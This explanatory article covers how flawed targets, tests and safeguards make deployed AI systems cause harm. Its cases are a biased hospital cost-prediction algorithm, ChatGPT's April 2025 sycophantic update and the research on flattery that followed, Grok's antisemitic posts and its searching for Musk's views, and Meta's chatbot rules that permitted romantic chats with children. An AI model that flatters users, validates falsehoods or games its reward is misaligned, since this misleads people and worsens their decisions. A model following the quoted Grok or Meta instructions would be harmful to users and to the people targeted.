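# How specification, measurement and enforcement difficulties produce harmful behaviour in deployed AI models

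## How a deployed model gets its behaviour

A deployed AI model is one that the public or an organisation already uses. The best known are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which answer written requests in ordinary language. These models can do harm that nobody at the company intended, even without being unusually capable. The way they get their behaviour helps explain how. Developers shape it indirectly, over several stages of training, testing and product design, rather than writing it out line by line.

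A specification defines good behaviour for the model, or for the people and programs that train it. It can be a written rule, a set of example answers or a score. Measurement is finding out how the model behaves, by testing it before release or watching it in real use. Enforcement is making the behaviour match the specification, through training, filters, limits on the product or human review.

### From text predictor to product

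A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the correct continuation more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue harmful text as fluently as harmless text. At this stage, the developer specifies the model's behaviour almost only by choosing the training text.

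Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI describes its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing a faulty ChatGPT update. Other developers' methods differ in detail but commonly follow the same order. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects ideal responses from people or existing models and trains the base model to produce similar answers. These examples are the specification at this stage, but they cover only the requests that somebody thought to include, so the model has to generalise from them to all other requests.

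Next comes reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the training system rates them with reward signals, and an update to the weights makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less so. For some tasks a program can do the rating, by checking a sum for instance. No simple program can check tact or usefulness, so developers turn to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two or more answers to the same prompt and rank them. They could never rank every answer that training produces, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y), and the developer fits these numbers so that

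P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about an 88% chance of winning the comparison. From then on the reward model stands in for the people. The chatbot trains to raise its average score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and far outside that range a high score means little.

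Developers train a commercial chatbot on several such signals at once. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers, and agreement with its Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave. The weights on these signals matter as much as the signals do. In an invented example, one answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for readability, while another scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, the first answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.58. If the two qualities count equally, the second scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards the less accurate answer.

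Most deliberate measurement happens between training and release. In spring 2025 OpenAI ran fixed sets of test cases on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treated the results as a proxy for the model's usefulness. Its experts also talked to each new model at length. Safety evaluations could block a launch, while tests for invented facts and deception mostly tracked overall progress. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

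The trained model is only one part of the product. The provider also places a system prompt before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, with instructions on things like tone and forbidden topics. The system prompt both specifies the behaviour the provider wants and enforces it, and the provider can change it quickly. When the ChatGPT update of April 2025 went wrong, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

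Providers put filters around the model, usually separate programs that read the user's message or the draft answer and estimate how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate is above a threshold, the product refuses, substitutes another answer or passes the conversation to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold lets less harm through but blocks more legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, so the provider has to choose which mistakes to make. The provider can also limit the product itself, by checking users' ages or switching a feature off.

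After release, the provider monitors the model through complaints, ratings and samples of use. OpenAI admits that its tests will not catch everything and that real use helps it spot problems with subtle changes, such as a shift in tone, so the first users of a new version are part of the test.

Specification, measurement and enforcement can fail separately. Measurement failed in spring 2025, when the Model Spec already discouraged flattery but OpenAI had no launch test for it. Enforcement can fail even when the rule is clear and tests have found the fault. Training shifts the probabilities of responses to the prompts it samples but does not prohibit any response, so it may not cover an unusual wording or a message late in a long conversation. A system prompt is more text for the model to condition on, so it makes some answers likelier but guarantees none. A filter can block an answer outright,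 but only if it detects the problem. A wrong specification is hardest to notice when measurement and enforcement both work, because the model then passes every check.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and a hospital algorithm

Specifications go wrong in this way because developers can rarely measure what they want. They use a proxy, a measurable stand-in, such as a thumbs-up for a good answer or an exam score for medical skill. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

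A US hospital algorithm shows how much harm a reasonable proxy can do. Hospitals use commercial software to allocate scarce places in care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used product's risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

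The software did not take race as an input. The fault lay in its label, the quantity it learned to predict. Hospitals wanted to know who would need care, but insurance records do not include future need, so the developers used the next year's medical costs. Sick people do cost more, but Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to mistrust and bias between patients and doctors. The software was nearly unbiased as a predictor of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Actuaries had compared ten such tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Because that test used the same proxy as the specification, it could not reveal what was wrong with the proxy.

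To measure the size of the gap, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure no working software achieved. For a practical remedy, they trained new predictors in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The predictor trained on chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate at predicting costs, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the predictor trained on total cost.

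Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors saw extra information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme, yet 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection at the same scores would have produced. Changing the label reduced the bias far more. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from nearly 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With the new label, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

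The problem persisted after that trial. In October 2019 New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was accurate, but the problem was that the model was used to measure need. More than four years later Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the US Senate's finance committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He urged public health programmes to pay only for software whose developers state plainly what it predicts, so that nobody could sell a cost predictor as a measure of need.

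Federal regulation now partly addresses the problem. A 2024 rule forbids hospitals and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about care. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) dates this general ban to July 2024. Since May 2025, the rule has also required these organizations to look for tools that risk discriminating and to reduce that risk. But in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, this duty is limited to tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected trait. The product that Obermeyer's team studied left race out, so only the general ban seems to apply to it. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the rest remain in force, according to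 a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

Hospitals had assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain most from extra care, so need was itself a proxy for benefit. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) tested this assumption among people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Choosing patients by predicted benefit led to meaningfully fewer acute care visits than choosing them by predicted risk. This was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, but outreach and engagement rates were similar in the two groups, so the result is probably not due to one group being easier to reach.

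The hospital case lacks one element of Goodhart's law, which is pressure to raise the measure. Cost and need had already diverged before anyone built the software, and no one was trying to raise a patient's costs. Reinforcement learning does apply this pressure. The model tries many answers, and training reinforces those that score well, even if they do so for a bad reason. A small gap between the score and the intended goal can therefore widen during training. In extreme cases, a model meets the literal terms of its task without doing the intended work, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

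### Why the failures do not depend on advanced AI

The failures described here do not depend on whether future systems might outwit their makers or pursue aims of their own, which is the concern of much writing on AI risk. The hospital software held no conversations and had no plans. It only turned insurance claims into a number, and an imperfect target was enough to make it cause harm. An imperfect test or safeguard can also be enough.

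Some of these faults shrink as models improve. A model that knows more medicine should make fewer medical errors, other things being equal. But greater ability improves performance on whatever target the developer has set without correcting the target, and it can even make matters worse. Extra input data generally improves the prediction of a proxy, but when the label is biased, the same data can worsen the prediction of what people want to know. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients the software identifies.

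Every target is imperfect, but most answers from most chatbots hurt nobody. Harm follows only when the gap between the target and what developers intended affects something a person depends on, such as a diagnosis. When a model has many users, even rare failures happen many times.

### The model, the provider and the user

Reports of harm from AI often fail to distinguish between three causes that call for different remedies. The first is the model's own tendency, meaning how it responds to ordinary requests from people who want nothing harmful. If it invents legal cases when a student asks for sources, the likely remedy is in training. The second is the provider's product decisions, including what to put in the system prompt, which features to offer and to whom, and whether to launch despite doubts. Two companies could build products on the same model and cause quite different amounts of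 harm. The third is the user's intent. Someone who asks for a threatening letter and gets one has found a weakness in the safeguards, but the model may never write such a letter unprompted.

In the hospital case, the software tended to underrate Black patients' needs. Optum made a product decision when it sold a cost predictor for choosing patients, and hospitals made another when they based enrolment on its score. The software could cause harm even if nobody using it intended any. Many cases are harder to classify, because a user's request, a model's tendency and a company's choice of features can all contribute to a single answer.

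The distinction also affects what a test can find. OpenAI wrote that, in spring 2025, the safety evaluations that could stop a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. But a test built around malicious requests reveals little about how a model responds to someone who asks in good faith and believes the answer.

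## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when the model should correct them. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

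### The launch and the rollback

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or how much influence it lost, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

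*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how the update passed its tests. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users in an A/B test. The winner was a version that staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the product team treated the rate at which people returned as an important measure. A spokesperson told the reporters that this rate shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people may also come back to a chatbot because it praises them, so a high return rate does not prove that they find it useful.

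HH also went through a hands-on trial by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have settled the matter, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI relied on its favourable numbers despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

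OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT had even supported delusions and destructive ideas. After monitoring usage and feedback over the weekend, OpenAI had decided by Sunday 27 April to withdraw the update. On Monday, with the rollback under way, the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room to find the cause. They concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI published its first statement late on Tuesday 29 April.

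OpenAI could undo one update in a day, but the model it restored had a similar fault. OpenAI described that model, a late-March update known internally as GG, as more balanced. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the updates he meant. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

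### How training amplifies agreement

OpenAI's explanation leaves open how a liking for agreement among raters could change a model's behaviour so much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out a mechanism. They analysed the standard form of RLHF, including its penalty for drift from the starting model. If this training works perfectly, it gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

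π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

π_base is the starting model's probability for the answer, r is the answer's reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the optimisation pressure, and a higher β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

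In an invented example, a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Agreement gets a reward of 1 and correction gets 0.5. With β at 2, agreement has a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and correction a weight of 0.8 × e¹ ≈ 2.17, so the trained model agrees about 40% of the time. With β at 4, the weights are 10.92 and 5.91, and it agrees about 65% of the time. This increase comes from the added pressure, since the rewards are the same in both cases.

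If correction received a higher reward than agreement, the same formula would push agreement below 20%. Human feedback can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on which type of answer scores higher. The effect also depends on the starting model. If it is accurate on the subject and agrees only 1% of the time, the rewards in the example raise agreement to just 7% at a β of 4.

A developer who looks only at average rewards could miss the problem. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0.2, while the tenth earns 2 because it is unusually charming. Agreement then earns 0.38 on average, less than the 0.5 for correction, and training at a β of 0.5 makes agreement slightly rarer. But at a β of 4, the model agrees about 91% of the time, because the exponential gives the few charming answers far more weight.

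Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. They then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, which is another way of applying optimisation pressure. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

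Shapira and colleagues also derived a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the first example, a penalty of 0.5 would make the two rewards equal and hold agreement at 20%. The training system needs to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer only hints at it, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Other researchers reduced sycophancy with a penalty of this kind in earlier experiments, but the derived version has not been tested to see whether it preserves more of the benefits of human feedback.

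The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, and commercial training has neither. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's reward signals either, so their work shows how user ratings could have produced the April behaviour but does not prove that they did. They conjecture that sycophancy increases when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. This closely fits ChatGPT, where thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt.

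### Human ratings, AI judges and memory

The size of the effect depends on how strongly people prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) found this preference to be weak. The study distinguished warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement, in which a model validates something that calls for correction or qualification. An AI grader made the distinction and matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items.

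The researchers applied the grader to three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative; the rest were ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters playing the user) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
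| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. The datasets differed when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. The gap between the datasets fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions, any of which could explain it.

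Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because people generally reward flattery. The results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, since a reward can be higher for correction on most prompts but higher for agreement on a third of them, and training acts on each prompt separately. The Meta team also examined the ratings without training a model on them, so its figures measure what raters chose, not how much sycophancy those choices would produce after optimisation.

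Developers also use AI models as judges in training, and the instructions for these judges can accidentally favour agreement. The Meta researchers selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge reward flattery. They asked Claude Opus to write a scoring guide for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately with each guide and with a guide that favoured the opposite of the value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the guides that emphasised the values and 36.9% with their opposites. This gap of about 3 points was up from 0.34 points after ten steps. All 20 values showed a gap in the same direction, while values chosen at random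 had mixed effects. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can teach a model to agree too much, but not how often this happens in commercial training, because the researchers picked values that were likely to encourage flattery and tested only one small model.

Personal information had a larger effect and required no training. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. The description raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. A long earlier conversation about science and coding reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, while long personal conversations raised it by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when they came from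 a different person. The description had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the user's message.

The April update included changes to memory. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta experiment provides such evidence for a wide range of models, though only under test conditions. The users were synthetic, and the messages were written to provoke agreement from those particular users. In a real product, memories may be sparse or inaccurate. The 7-point figure therefore measures how sensitive models are to a user profile, and the increase in ordinary use could be quite different.

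### What flattery does to users

Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT's validation of users in crisis contributed to deaths. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues looked for subtler harm in the general population. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed something a user had done or was considering. On general requests for advice, the models did so about 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

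The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, but this figure and the one for general advice count only answers that took an explicit position. For the typical model, those were only 885 of 3,027 answers to requests for advice and 1,432 of 6,560 answers to harmful statements. When the models took a side, they were much more likely than people to approve, but they explicitly approved of far fewer than 47% of all the harmful statements.

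The evidence of harm comes from three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do.

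In the live chat, the sycophantic version raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, or about 25%. It reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 0.49 points, or about 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where belief rose by 43–62% and willingness fell by 21–28%. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

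People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to the same adviser. OpenAI had measured similar quantities in its A/B test. A version whose flattery made people less willing to apologise could therefore win such a test, partly because of that flattery.

The comparison with human advisers has drawn criticism. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University that Science published in July 2026, accepted that the experiments had established a causal link but questioned their method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes its main objection, that popular online comments may not represent real social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human baseline is right for a product that people use as adviser, editor and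 assistant at once. They had deliberately chosen people with no stake in the dispute, and the result held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They conceded that friends or relatives might answer differently. The objection applies to the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but largely not to the experiments, which compared one chatbot reply with another.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared approval only with disapproval, without a neutral reply, because they found that readers often took attempts at neutrality as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. The experiments also covered a single session and mostly measured intentions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, a follow-up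 from May 2026, points to longer-term harm to people's dealings with each other.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine does not seem to protect them from its flattery. In one of the Science experiments, participants who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed that a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label. The labels changed how people perceived the AI but not how much it influenced them. Protecting users therefore depends more on developers, who can change the AI's answers.

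### Training for warmth

OpenAI wanted the April update to make ChatGPT's personality more intuitive, and says it did not intend the flattery. An experiment in Nature suggests that changing a model's conversational style can also affect the accuracy of its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep their content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

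The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, although the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30. The gap grew to 11 points when the user's message included a false belief. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, so accuracy fell most for users who might be especially vulnerable.

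Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower, so the warmth probably caused the errors. Asking a model to be warm through its system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so a provider could cause some of the damage without retraining.

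Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, so some of the added sycophancy may come from teaching the models to validate people. A friendly style without validation might do less damage. In the Science experiments, the content of the advice significantly affected how participants judged their own conduct, but a warm, human-like tone did not. Friendly wording may therefore be less dangerous than the changes in content that a model learns when a developer trains it to sound friendly.

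Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who relied on such tests would have approved most of the warm models. OpenAI's evaluations had similarly looked good before the April launch.

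### OpenAI's changes and later scores

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on trials. It also planned an early testing phase for interested users, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In training, it said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This could correct for answers that please users at first and disappoint them later, but users who remain happy with bad advice would still rate it highly.

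OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and scored much better on the company's sycophancy test, where a lower score means less sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

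Some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, including "friendly". The company now had a test for sycophancy, but it still had commercial reasons to please users.

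Other tests of newer models give conflicting results. An April 2026 leaderboard on Wizwand puts the sycophancy rate at 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, 53% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-4o, compared with 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 therefore did worse than GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had been trying to improve on. A single leaderboard is weak evidence, but other tests also disagree with each other. Gemini is the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which measures social validation. The Meta study found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88% across its 14 models before it added any personal information.

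Part of the difficulty is that a good assistant should sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees. A model that never did so would score highly on a test of resistance to pressure, but it would ignore users who were right. *SycoBench-600* (2026) therefore tests whether models accept correct suggestions and resist wrong ones. Results varied widely across the seven assistants tested, and models that were willing to change their answers did not necessarily do so when they should have.

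An average rate of sycophancy can also hide much higher rates on particular topics. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on real conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

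## Written instructions that produced harm at Grok, Meta and Gemini

A numerical reward pushed ChatGPT towards flattery. Companies also specify behaviour in written instructions, which can fail in several ways. One of Meta's rules for its chatbots was itself wrong, because following it would have harmed children. Google had a reasonable aim for its Gemini chatbot, but Gemini applied it to pictures where it made no sense. The instructions behind the antisemitic posts of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were also far too general. A newer version of Grok then filled a gap in its instructions in a way xAI had not intended.

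### Grok's posts of July 2025

Grok replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network. On 8 July 2025 its replies included antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and it called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. In one thread it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the video the screenshot appears to come from was on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and that the account seems unrelated to the woman. Grok also made an insinuation about the surname on the account. According to CBS News, when users asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism.

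xAI apologised late that Friday and explained what had happened, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds Grok on X had brought back a set of obsolete instructions. To find out which ones mattered, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. It identified three passages:

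- Grok speaks bluntly and does not mind offending "people who are politically correct".
- Grok should work out a post's tone, context and language, and mirror them in its reply.
- Grok should answer "just like a human" and hold the reader's interest, without repeating information from the original post.

The model received these sentences together with the post it was answering. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post therefore produces a joke in reply to a joke, but makes an extremist reply more likely under extremist posts. The other two passages also discouraged restraint. xAI said that Grok had prioritised consistency with earlier posts over responding responsibly or refusing, and had reinforced leanings users had already shown, including hate speech. Musk blamed the chatbot for being "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted,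 so provocation by users cannot explain all of them.

The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday, when xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The company says it noticed the replies that morning, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after that. xAI deleted several posts, removed the obsolete code, restructured the system and began publishing the new system prompt. The revised instructions, which The Decoder quotes, told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media and X users are biased. They also let it ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a political question.

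A second change makes the cause harder to isolate. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The worst posts came after the update of 7 July, which supports xAI's account, but both sets of instructions encouraged the same kind of behaviour. Outsiders cannot repeat the ablations on code that xAI has removed, so they cannot tell how much the earlier line contributed. xAI removed that line from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but the prompt for its next model, Grok 4, allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported.

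According to The Decoder, tests by The New York Times showed that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the newspaper's questions by 11 July. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the instructions had not overridden everything the model had learned in training.

A company can change a prompt in minutes, so it is important to control who changes it and who checks the result. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, found no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the system prompt in xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025, six weeks after the posts. xAI had described the July change as unexpected rather than unauthorised, but a review before launch could catch either kind.

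Within days, Grok 4 showed a different fault, which its prompt had not called for. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI. It then searched for what the company or Musk had said, to match their views. According to The Decoder, its instructions for contentious topics were to consult sources from all sides, and they did not mention Musk's opinions. It did not search for Musk's views when asked for the best type of mango. When users asked for its surname, which it does not have, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI adjusted the prompts to cover both questions, but could do so only after users had found the gaps.

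### Meta's rules for chats with children

Meta's written rules permitted harmful outputs. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which covered the company's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* describes it as 200 pages long. It listed acceptable and unacceptable outputs for the people who build and train Meta's AI products, and included a section on users who describe themselves as children. One rule read, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The standards also allowed chatbots to produce false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News.

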